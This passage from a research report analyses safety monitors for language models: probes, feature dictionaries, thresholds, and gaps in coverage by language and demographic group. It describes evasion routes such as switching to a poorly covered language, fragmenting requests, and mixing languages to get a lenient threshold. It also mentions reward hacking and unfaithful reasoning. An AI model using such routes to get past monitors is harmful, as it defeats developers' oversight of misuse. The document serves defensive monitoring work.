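Medical models provide the best direct evidence on demographic groups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small neural networks to detect disease from the outputs of existing image models. They used chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, with about 10,500 patients for training and 3,000 for testing. Using the same thresholds for all patients, they measured how often the networks labelled an X-ray healthy when it showed a disease or other finding.

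The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was than in the largest age or racial group. BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO are the image models. "Erased" means the researchers had first removed the information about age, sex and race that a linear probe could use.

| Group | BiomedCLIP | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO | RAD-DINO, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
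| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The gaps are large, but group size doesn't explain them. Asian patients were also fewer than the largest group, yet their gap was near zero. With BiomedCLIP, the networks missed slightly less disease in patients aged 80 and over than in the largest age group. On a second dataset, the gaps were small and followed a different pattern. The study didn't measure how common each group was in the image models' own training data.

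The smaller gaps after erasure suggest that shifted scores cause some of the problem. Younger patients are probably healthier on average, so a network that encodes age may shift all their scores towards "healthy", even for those who are ill. Erasing age would reduce this shift without adding any information about disease. Erasure reduced the gap for patients under 40 in all three runs with BiomedCLIP, but the change for Black patients was too uncertain to count as an improvement. AUROC for each group would show how much of the remaining gap a new threshold could close.

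*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), a study of brain scans, found a clearer link with rarity, but for equipment rather than people. The AUROC of its disease probes was broadly similar across age, sex and race. It differed mainly between makes of scanner, on two types of scan, and Siemens scanners had produced most of the pretraining scans. Groups with similar AUROCs can still have different miss rates at a shared threshold, so the brain and chest results are compatible.

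Feature dictionaries can also mix a patient's race with stereotypes. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that distinguished Black from white patients' hospital notes with an AUROC of 0.72, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding latent had an AUROC of 0.63 and also fired on mentions of cocaine and incarceration. Strengthening it made the model far more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent.

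That is evidence that the model is biased, not that a monitor works less well for Black patients. But a note about cocaine could make the latent fire whatever the patient's race, which would matter to anyone using it to detect mentions of race. Existing labels for other latents were also misleading on hospital notes. One latent labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs often fired on heart valve replacements.

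## How much new data does it take to repair a monitor?

A few dozen labelled examples can be enough to reset a threshold or improve a probe, but repairing a dictionary takes tens of millions of tokens or more. Most of the evidence comes from English and other well-supported languages, so low-resource languages may need more data. The right repair depends on how the monitor fails.

| What the developer changes | New data required | What it can repair |
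|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Tens to hundreds of examples, mostly harmless | Shifted scores |
| Probe | Tens to thousands of labelled examples | Weak separation, if the model encodes the property along another direction |
| Dictionary | Tens of millions to a billion tokens of unlabelled text | Missing latents |
| Model | Much more training text in the language | A property that the model doesn't encode |

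### Resetting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues improved refusals in low-resource languages by setting thresholds with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language. But 32 harmless prompts are too few to reliably keep the false-alarm rate very low. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless prompts, on average 1/(n + 1) of new harmless prompts will score higher, which is 3% for n = 32. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the developer would need 299 harmless prompts, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

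Setting a monitor's threshold on ordinary requests in a language takes little labelling. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a threshold that flags the highest-scoring 1% will have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But without harmful examples, the developer won't know how many harmful requests the monitor catches.

### Adding a few examples to a probe

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much a few examples improve a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, where a model's mistake could cause serious harm. They trained the probe on about 8,000 synthetic examples, then on a small sample from the test setting. In a post about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples and to more than 0.97 with 256, which closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score.

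Even with 256 examples from the target setting, probes trained on those alone did worse than probes trained on synthetic data first. A developer with a few examples in a new language would probably do better to adjust an existing probe with them than to train one from scratch.

However, the experiment did not test this repair in low-resource languages. Its four datasets covered chatbot conversations, tool use and two kinds of medical text. The multilingual dataset, Aya Redteaming, had no examples set aside for training, so the researchers tested only the original probe on it. They reported a single AUROC of 0.90 for the whole dataset. The synthetic data was 61% English, with the rest in Hindi, German and French.

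### One to ten harmful examples

Harmful examples in a rare language are probably much scarcer than harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes under a similar imbalance. The probes had to detect spam in one task and dishonest answers in the other, with 1,750 legitimate emails and 340 honest answers as the respective negative examples.

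The table shows how much these large sets of negatives helped compared with equal numbers of positives and negatives, averaged over the five best probes.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
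| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, trained on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, trained on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negative examples helped most when positive ones were very scarce, but the benefit did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages. Adding thousands of harmless English prompts may therefore not improve the probe in Swahili.

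The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, performance fell, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

These results may not hold in low-resource languages, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples where the model itself could identify the right answer, such as whether an email was spam. This is reasonable for testing whether a probe can read information the model has, but it excludes cases where the model fails to identify the property, which may be common in Yoruba or Khmer. Neither task involved a low-resource language.

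### Reading the layer where languages align

Another approach is to choose a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar activations, so that a probe trained on some languages will work in others. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, did this for Llama 3.3 70B. A conference later published the paper as *MULTIGUARD*. They scored each layer by

U = mean of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − mean of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j,

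where eᵢ is the activation for an English sentence, lᵢ is the activation for its translation, and lⱼ is the activation for a translation of a different sentence. The second term corrects for similarity that all sentences share. Calculating U takes parallel text, in this case about 1,000 sentences per language, but no labels for harm.

Layer 57 of 81 was the best. A classifier at that layer averaged 73% accuracy on four toxicity benchmarks, compared with 59 to 68% at three other layers.

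To train the classifier, Verma and colleagues took 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and translated them into 28 other languages and 8 ciphers, such as one that shifts each letter by two. This produced about 103,000 examples without any new human labels. The table compares the classifier with two text monitors: PolyGuard, which was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and the stricter version of AegisGuard.

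| Monitor | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | Accuracy, ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88% | 86% | 73% |
| PolyGuard | 94% | 79% | 21% |
| AegisGuard | 88% | 76% | 83% |

OMNIGuard's accuracy barely falls in low-resource languages, but its low-resource group is broad. The overall average for its 53 natural languages implies that only about 13 counted as high-resource. The 53 include all 17 languages that Aziz and colleagues class as high- or medium-resource, so at least four of those 17 must be in OMNIGuard's low-resource group.

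The accuracy figures also provide little information about false alarms. Many of the benchmarks evidently contain only harmful prompts, since a classifier that almost never raised an alarm scored close to zero on them. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. This probably explains how AegisGuard could be 83% accurate on ciphers, which it is unlikely to understand. OMNIGuard lost its advantage over PolyGuard on the two translated benchmarks that clearly include harmless text, where OMNIGuard was 77% and 75% accurate and PolyGuard was 78% and 77% accurate.

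The classifier transferred to languages absent from its training examples, including Zulu, Lao and Amharic. Its accuracy on all the languages and ciphers left out of training was 82%, compared with 85% when the rest were included. A third of those left out were ciphers, which probably lowered the average.

A probe's accuracy still depends on how well the model understands the input. OMNIGuard tended to be more accurate in languages where Llama was better at judging whether a film review was positive or negative. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the model doesn't understand the language.

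### Training a dictionary on rare text

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), dictionaries for an image model were much worse at finding fish body parts that appeared in few image patches. The researchers suggest collecting more data, sampling it selectively or changing the training algorithm.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) had already tried selective sampling and a new training objective on text. They used a seed of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a large web corpus, then continued training a general dictionary on the retrieved text. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by shared keywords, especially on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on similar papers but worsened them on other physics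 text.

They also changed the loss to give more weight to text that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Instead of averaging the losses L₁, …, L_N over a batch, they minimised

L̃ = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)].

When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each example's weight in an update is proportional to exp(t Lᵢ), so with t = 3 an example with a loss of 2 counts about 20 times as much as one with a loss of 1. Rare concepts benefit because dictionaries usually reconstruct them badly, but garbled text may get extra weight for the same reason.

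The specialised dictionary had latents for more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on general web text, and the new loss increased the difference. The researchers counted a term as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. This test is rough because a latent can promote a word without responding to the concept.

A second experiment tested whether specialised dictionaries are more useful in practice. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers then removed latents that carried information about gender. Accuracy for the worst-performing group was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones, which they had trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five biographies. But when they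 also retrained the classifier, accuracy was 89.0% and 89.5%, so the choice of dictionary hardly mattered.

### Adding a small dictionary for each language

A newer method leaves the original dictionary unchanged and trains a second one on the original's reconstruction error. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) first trained a dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B on educational web pages in English. For each new language, they then trained a dictionary with 1,024 latents to predict x − x̂, the part of the activation the first one missed. Adding the two outputs gives a better reconstruction. The table shows the share of variance explained, which was 72% on general English text.

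| Language | Original dictionary | With the added dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 57% | 74% |
| German | 56% | 73% |
| Italian | 54% | 74% |
| Portuguese | 53% | 74% |
| Polish | 51% | 75% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| Japanese | 35% | 70% |

These figures also directly measure how faithfully one dictionary describes different languages, which most studies of dictionaries don't do. The original dictionary missed 65% of the variance in Japanese and 28% in English. However, the texts were not translations of one another, and none of the seven languages is low-resource. The gap also depends on the dictionary. Llama Scope missed 34% of the variance in Russian and 33% in general English text.

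The repair used 1 billion tokens of text for each language. With fewer than 100 million, the added dictionary could reduce the variance explained in general English text by up to 31%. This interference became small after about 200 million tokens. A web corpus would need 400 billion tokens to contain that much text in a language that makes up 0.05% of it.

Retraining the whole dictionary on Russian raised the variance it explained in Russian to 83% but lowered the variance it explained in English to 52%. A developer who needs to cover all users would therefore do better to add a small second dictionary or to train one on many languages from the start. *Multilingual Steering by Design* shows, using paired dictionaries, that training on many languages need not take more text in total.

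A dictionary can be trained on less text if it only has to work on one narrow subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained dictionaries from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general Gemma Scope dictionaries. The same approach could suit a monitor for dangerous chemistry, but better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better detection. Neither study tested a harm monitor.

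### What a few examples cannot do

New examples can help a probe find a distinction only if the model's activations already contain it. If the model doesn't encode whether text in a particular language is harmful, the developer would have to train the model further or replace it. Either would change the activations, so the developer would also have to check the existing probes and dictionaries and probably retrain them.

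Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always separate 64 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The probe must therefore be tested on separate examples to see whether it has learned anything useful. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless test prompts, a measured AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.11, so testing a repaired monitor may take more labelled data than repairing it.

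Good labels are also harder to get for the inputs where a monitor most needs repair. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their data and compared a sample of the labels with their own judgements. Two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the examples overall but on only 58% of those from Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural background. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 87% of the examples overall and 75% of the Aya examples. Its labels may be even less reliable in languages it handles poorly, and the developer may know few native speakers who could correct them.

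### Is machine translation a good substitute?

Translated examples are useful for training a probe, as OMNIGuard's results suggest, but translation errors make them a poor basis for setting its threshold or testing it.

Suppose that translation errors effectively swap the labels of a random share ρ of the examples, in a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages becomes

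(1 − 2ρ)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the true average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference is shorter but points the same way. With ρ = 0.2, the developer would need about 2.8 times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well, which is affordable when translation is cheap.

Real errors are unlikely to be so random. If a translator always turns the same harmless idiom into something violent, more translations will only repeat the error. Translated prompts can also miss local harms, and people may phrase their requests differently from a translation. Both could shift the monitor's scores, so a threshold that works on translations may fail on real requests.

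Testing on translations can hide these failures. Verma and colleagues used machine translation for many of their test prompts as well as their training data, so the probe may have benefited from quirks common to both. On text written by native speakers that included harmless examples, OMNIGuard was 69% accurate in Thai and 73% in Ukrainian. These tests used toxic language rather than harmful requests, so translation may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

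*X-Guard* (2025) instead uses one model to translate each input and a second, a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters, to read the translation. The classifier doesn't have to be trained in every language, but a bad translation can remove the evidence of harm. Running two extra models on every request also gives up the main advantage of a probe, which is that it adds little computation.

For a low-resource language, a developer can sensibly train the probe on translated examples and keep most of the native speakers' examples for calibration and testing. If there are enough native speakers' examples, the developer can also use some to adjust the probe. One probe may cover several languages, as Datta and colleagues' multilingual hallucination probes did.

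## Can oversight rely on monitors with uneven coverage?

Developers can use a monitor with uneven coverage as one layer of oversight, but they shouldn't count on it in languages where nobody has measured how much it misses. The published accounts of three monitors for large commercial models give no results by language, and a good overall score can hide a serious gap. Extra checks for rare languages should take fairly few resources if these languages make up little of a developer's traffic.

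### What developers report

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that detects cyber misuse of Beam, a model from Reflection AI.

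| Monitor | Main breakdown of results | Languages named | Recall by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Type of prompt, such as long documents or jailbreaks | None | Not reported |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Version of the system | None | Not reported |
| Alfano and colleagues | Source of the conversation, and whether the harm is in the request or the model's help | None | Not reported |

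The monitors may still work well in other languages, and the developers may have checked. All three groups trained or tested on real traffic, which presumably contains many languages. A developer may keep recall by language private because attackers could use it to choose a language, but it could still share the results with outside evaluators. Alfano and colleagues cite two more accounts of activation monitors, from OpenAI and the research company Goodfire, which may include results by language.

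The breakdowns that developers do publish show how much performance can vary. The table gives results for the Beam probe at thresholds that flagged at most 1% of harmless conversations in the validation data. Gray Swan and Handshake are outside vendors.

| Source of test conversations | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Real deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% |
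| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.8% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.6% |
| All | 80.2% | 1.0% |

A reader who saw only the overall figure would overestimate recall on real deployment data by more than seven points.

Kramár and colleagues report an even larger contrast. They score each monitor by a weighted error rate that mostly reflects false alarms on ordinary traffic. Their simplest linear probe had a weighted error of only 6.2%, although it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long documents. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.6% and missed 3% of those attacks, but it missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a narrative. An average could hide differences between languages in the same way.

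### How an average hides a weak language

Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests in most languages but only 30% in a few weak ones. If the weak languages account for a share s of all harmful requests, overall recall is

0.9(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.9 − 0.6s.

| Share of harmful requests in weak languages | Overall recall | Share of all misses that are in weak languages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.8% | 12.5% |
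| 20% | 78% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

At 2%, the gap lowers overall recall by 1.2 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. The monitor is the same in every row, so the 88.8% figure depends as much on the mix of languages in the test set as on the monitor.

A language's share of ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its share of future attacks, because anyone who discovers the gap can switch to a language in which the monitor performs poorly, using translation tools if they don't speak it. If the monitor's errors were independent, an attacker who sent the same request in three such languages would get at least one version past it 97% of the time. If the monitor had 90% recall in each language, the figure would be 27%.

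Those three attempts would also trigger at least one alarm 66% of the time. Unlike blocking individual requests, reviewing an account's other requests after an alarm could therefore help a developer catch some of what the monitor missed.

### How many examples each language needs

A developer who wants to show that a monitor misses at most a share α of harmful requests, with confidence 1 − δ, needs at least

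n = log δ / log(1 − α)

independent harmful examples, and the monitor must catch all of them. With α and δ both at 0.05, n is 59. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives this rule for false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies to misses. If the monitor misses one example, the developer needs 93 to support the same claim.

Few current monitors would pass. Even one that missed 3% of harmful requests would have just a 17% chance of catching all 59. For most monitors, estimating recall makes more sense than trying to prove that it exceeds 95%. With 100 harmful examples and recall near 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

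Large gaps in recall are much easier to find than small ones. A monitor with 90% recall would catch six or fewer of ten harmful requests only about 1% of the time, while one with 30% recall would catch that few 99% of the time. Ten good examples per language would be enough for a first screening, and the developer could then collect more in languages where recall looked poor.

A developer testing 50 languages with 59 examples each would need 2,950 examples, but each language's bound would have a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 50 bounds are correct, the developer would need about 135 examples per language, or 6,750 in total.

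The examples also have to be independent, so 59 rewordings of one request would not be enough. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone sampling traffic at random would have to read about 59,000 requests in a language to find 59 harmful ones. Native speakers could write realistic harmful requests with far less effort, but these may differ from the requests of real attackers.

### Would another kind of monitor cover the gaps?

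A probe can only detect what the monitored model encodes. A text monitor built on a different model doesn't have this limit, so it could work in a language that the monitored model handles badly. But text monitors have gaps too. In tests by Verma and colleagues, the text monitor PolyGuard lost more accuracy in low-resource languages than the activation-based OMNIGuard did. For hallucinations, probes did better than two methods based on sampled answers, even in Bengali.

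Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three text monitors, and the results depended on the task. In long agent conversations, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the best text monitor, which used the language model Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. On single requests, all three text monitors were slightly better than the probe at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones at false-alarm rates below 10%.

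The thresholds also carried over differently to single requests. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 2.0% of harmless security questions, while the text monitors flagged 0.1 to 0.3%. The text monitors also caught fewer harmful requests, 53 to 62% compared with 68% for the probe. These results don't show which kind of monitor would work better on Khmer, so a developer would have to test both.

A developer can translate requests into English and use a monitor that works well in English. Suppose translation preserves the evidence of harm in a share t of harmful requests, and the English monitor catches 90% of those and none of the others. Recall is then 0.9t. If t is 60%, recall is 54%, compared with 30% for the weak monitor in the earlier example. Translation gives higher recall than the weak monitor whenever t is above a third.

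This is a good reason to use translation where a probe is very weak, but not where the probe already works. An activation monitor can't use the translation directly, because the model's activations come from the original text. The developer would have to run the model again on the translation or give the translation to a text monitor, as *X-Guard* does. Either option takes more compute than a probe, but the developer could limit it to languages in which the probe is weak.

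Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI already monitors reasoning to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring.

How well this works across languages may depend on which language the model reasons in. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inputs in nine languages other than English, and had them reason either in English or in the input's language. Reasoning in English suits a monitor that works best in English, because the model may restate a foreign-language request in English as it reasons, without a separate translation step. However, if the model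 misunderstands the request, its reasoning will probably contain the same mistake. If the model reasons in the input's language, the monitor still has to read the rarer language, which it may handle less well.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models hints of varying difficulty. The rate at which models followed hints without acknowledging them was well above baseline for simple hints, but not for hints that required computation. If misuse follows the same pattern, written reasoning would reveal most about complex requests, where the model's help probably matters most. Dhoot's hints were not harmful requests, though, and reasoning that is faithful in English may not be faithful in Swahili. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*,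 measure faithfulness separately from accuracy and consistency across languages, and a developer who relies on written reasoning would need to do the same.

### Is a model less dangerous in a language it understands poorly?

Gaps in a monitor would matter less if the model were also much less useful to attackers in the same languages, and to some extent it is. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models gave more unusable replies and fewer harmful ones in lower-resource languages than in English.

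Whether the loss of ability is large enough depends on how much the monitor loses. Let q be the usefulness of the model's harmful help in a weak language, as a fraction of its usefulness in English. If the monitor's recall is r₁ in English and r₂ in the weak language, the harmful help that gets past it per request is 1 − r₁ in English and q(1 − r₂) in the weak language. The weak language is the safer one only if

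q < (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₂).

If recall is 90% in English and 30% in the weak language, the right-hand side is one seventh, so the model would have to be about 86% less useful in the weak language to offset the monitor's lower recall. In the study of tool use, harmful replies fell only from 64% to 53%. If the remaining harmful replies were as useful as those in English, q would be about 0.83, and nearly six times as much harmful help would get past the monitor in the weak language as in English. Those replies may well have been less useful, but they would have to be far less useful to reverse the result.

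Some jailbreaks also evade monitors by making a request harder to understand. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split a request into fragments and disguise the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Guessing would give about 25%. Evading a monitor can therefore remove much of the model's ability, but the loss varies a great deal, and the researchers warn that attackers can probably find methods with a smaller loss. Similarly, an attacker exploiting a language gap needs only one language that the model handles well and the monitor does not.

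The argument also leaves out the difference between reading a language and writing it. Someone can ask a question in Yoruba and request the answer in English, so the model has to understand Yoruba but can write in its best language. If the request is for computer code, most of the answer may look the same whatever language the request is in.

A monitor that also covers the model's output has a second chance to detect misuse it missed in the request. The Beam probe scores the model's reasoning, replies and tool calls as well as the user's request, whereas Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers discovered serious weaknesses about half as often when one classifier judged each reply together with the request as when separate classifiers judged inputs and outputs. Such a monitor might catch malware that a user requested in Khmer even if it missed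 the request. But the model's activations on the code still depend on the earlier Khmer text, so this needs testing.

Hallucination monitors, however, matter more when a model understands its input poorly. A model that understands Bengali poorly, for example, gives more false answers in Bengali. Poor comprehension is also temporary if developers keep improving their models in rare languages, so anyone who relies on it as a safeguard would have to check it again with each new model.

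### What false alarms cost ordinary speakers

In a language where a monitor works poorly, a developer could catch more harmful requests by lowering the alarm threshold, but the monitor would also flag more speakers who have done nothing wrong. If one request in a thousand is harmful, and the monitor catches 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, only about 0.6% of the requests it flags are harmful.

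The problem is worse for people who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects. Balani and Panda tested a Qwen probe trained on English. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, it could catch 90% of harmful Swahili prompts only by also flagging about 56% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. Ordinary requests would trigger far fewer alarms, but a nurse's questions about overdoses might trigger them regularly.

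Small false-alarm rates also add up over many steps or requests. Gao calculates that if each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten independent steps has a 40% chance of at least one. Similarly, a person who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the rate is 1%, and a 95% chance if it is 3%. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds on whole conversations because one false alarm can interrupt a long session.

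Overall figures hide this problem just as they hide misses. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of production traffic for refusal during a month-long trial. If a language made up 0.1% of that traffic and the system flagged 5% of its exchanges, those refusals would account for only 0.005 percentage points of the overall rate, even though the language's speakers would face refusals 100 times as often as the average user.

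A developer also cannot assume that a threshold will produce the intended false-alarm rate on other kinds of data. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the Beam probe flagged 0.6% of harmless coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations and 19.3% of Gray Swan's harmless conversations, although the last figure is very uncertain. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0%.

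The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it refuses to answer, all of the harm falls on the user, but if it runs a second monitor, the false alarm mostly just uses extra computation. Developers can therefore tolerate more false alarms in languages where the monitor is weak, as long as alarms don't lead directly to refusals.

### Setting thresholds by language

Where scores have only shifted, the developer can set a separate threshold for each language. Alfano and colleagues already do something similar for requests and replies, which have different typical scores. They first find a reference threshold for each that gives the same false-alarm rate on harmless passages, then move both by the same amount until the rate for whole conversations reaches the target. Applied to languages, the threshold would be

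threshold(L) = b(L) + c,

where b(L) is the reference threshold for language L and c is the common adjustment.

Per-language thresholds are harder to apply when a conversation mixes languages. If the system used the threshold for the conversation's main language, an attacker could add enough text in another language to get a more lenient threshold. Using the strictest threshold among the languages present would prevent that but cause more false alarms for people who mix languages every day.

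### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

Separate thresholds don't help when the scores for harmful and harmless inputs overlap, but a second monitor might. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and send the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

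This arrangement can fail in the languages where the second monitor is most needed. If the probe scores harmful requests in Khmer far below those in English, it will confidently classify many of the Khmer requests as harmless and never pass them to the second monitor. Anthropic's system has the same potential weakness, since its probe decides which exchanges the second classifier examines.

A simple remedy is to send every exchange in a poorly covered language to the second monitor, whatever the probe's score. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. If poorly covered languages made up 2% of traffic and the probe passed them on at the usual rate, sending all of them would raise the share passed on to about 7.4%. The second monitor would process about a third more traffic, but the system would still use far less compute than one that sent everything.

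The second monitor has to work in those languages, and its mistakes should differ from the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. But they trained the probe on scores from another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier misjudged requests in some language, the probe would have learned the same mistakes. A second monitor trained on native speakers' labels would be a better check.

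### Reconstruction error as a warning

For monitors built on a feature dictionary, a high reconstruction error could show that the latents are missing too much of the input. The developer would calculate the error for each request and use a different monitor when the error is unusually high. This method needs no labels and could also catch rare subjects in common languages, which a rule based on language would miss.

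For one dictionary that Koriagin and colleagues tested, a warning threshold chosen on English would probably flag almost everything in Japanese, because the dictionary missed more than twice as much of the variance in Japanese as in English. Those warnings may be a useful reason to distrust the dictionary for Japanese, but they can't identify which Japanese requests are unusual. To find those, the developer would have to compare each request with others in the same language.

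A low error doesn't prove safety, because the signal for harm may be a very small part of the activation. Researchers still need to show that high error predicts missed harm.

### Reporting results by language

A useful report would give the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate for each language at the threshold in use, and the number of harmful and harmless examples used to calculate each figure. It would also state whether native speakers wrote the examples or a machine translated them. An average over "low-resource languages" is a poor substitute because languages in that group can differ as much as Swahili and Amharic do.

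Some languages will have too little data for a reliable figure. Gao faced this problem in a test of web agents, which had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Guaranteeing at most 10% false alarms with 95% confidence requires 29, so the system did not set a threshold, even though the measured false-alarm rate would have been zero. Developers could likewise list languages with too few examples as untested and send their traffic to the second monitor until they collect enough.
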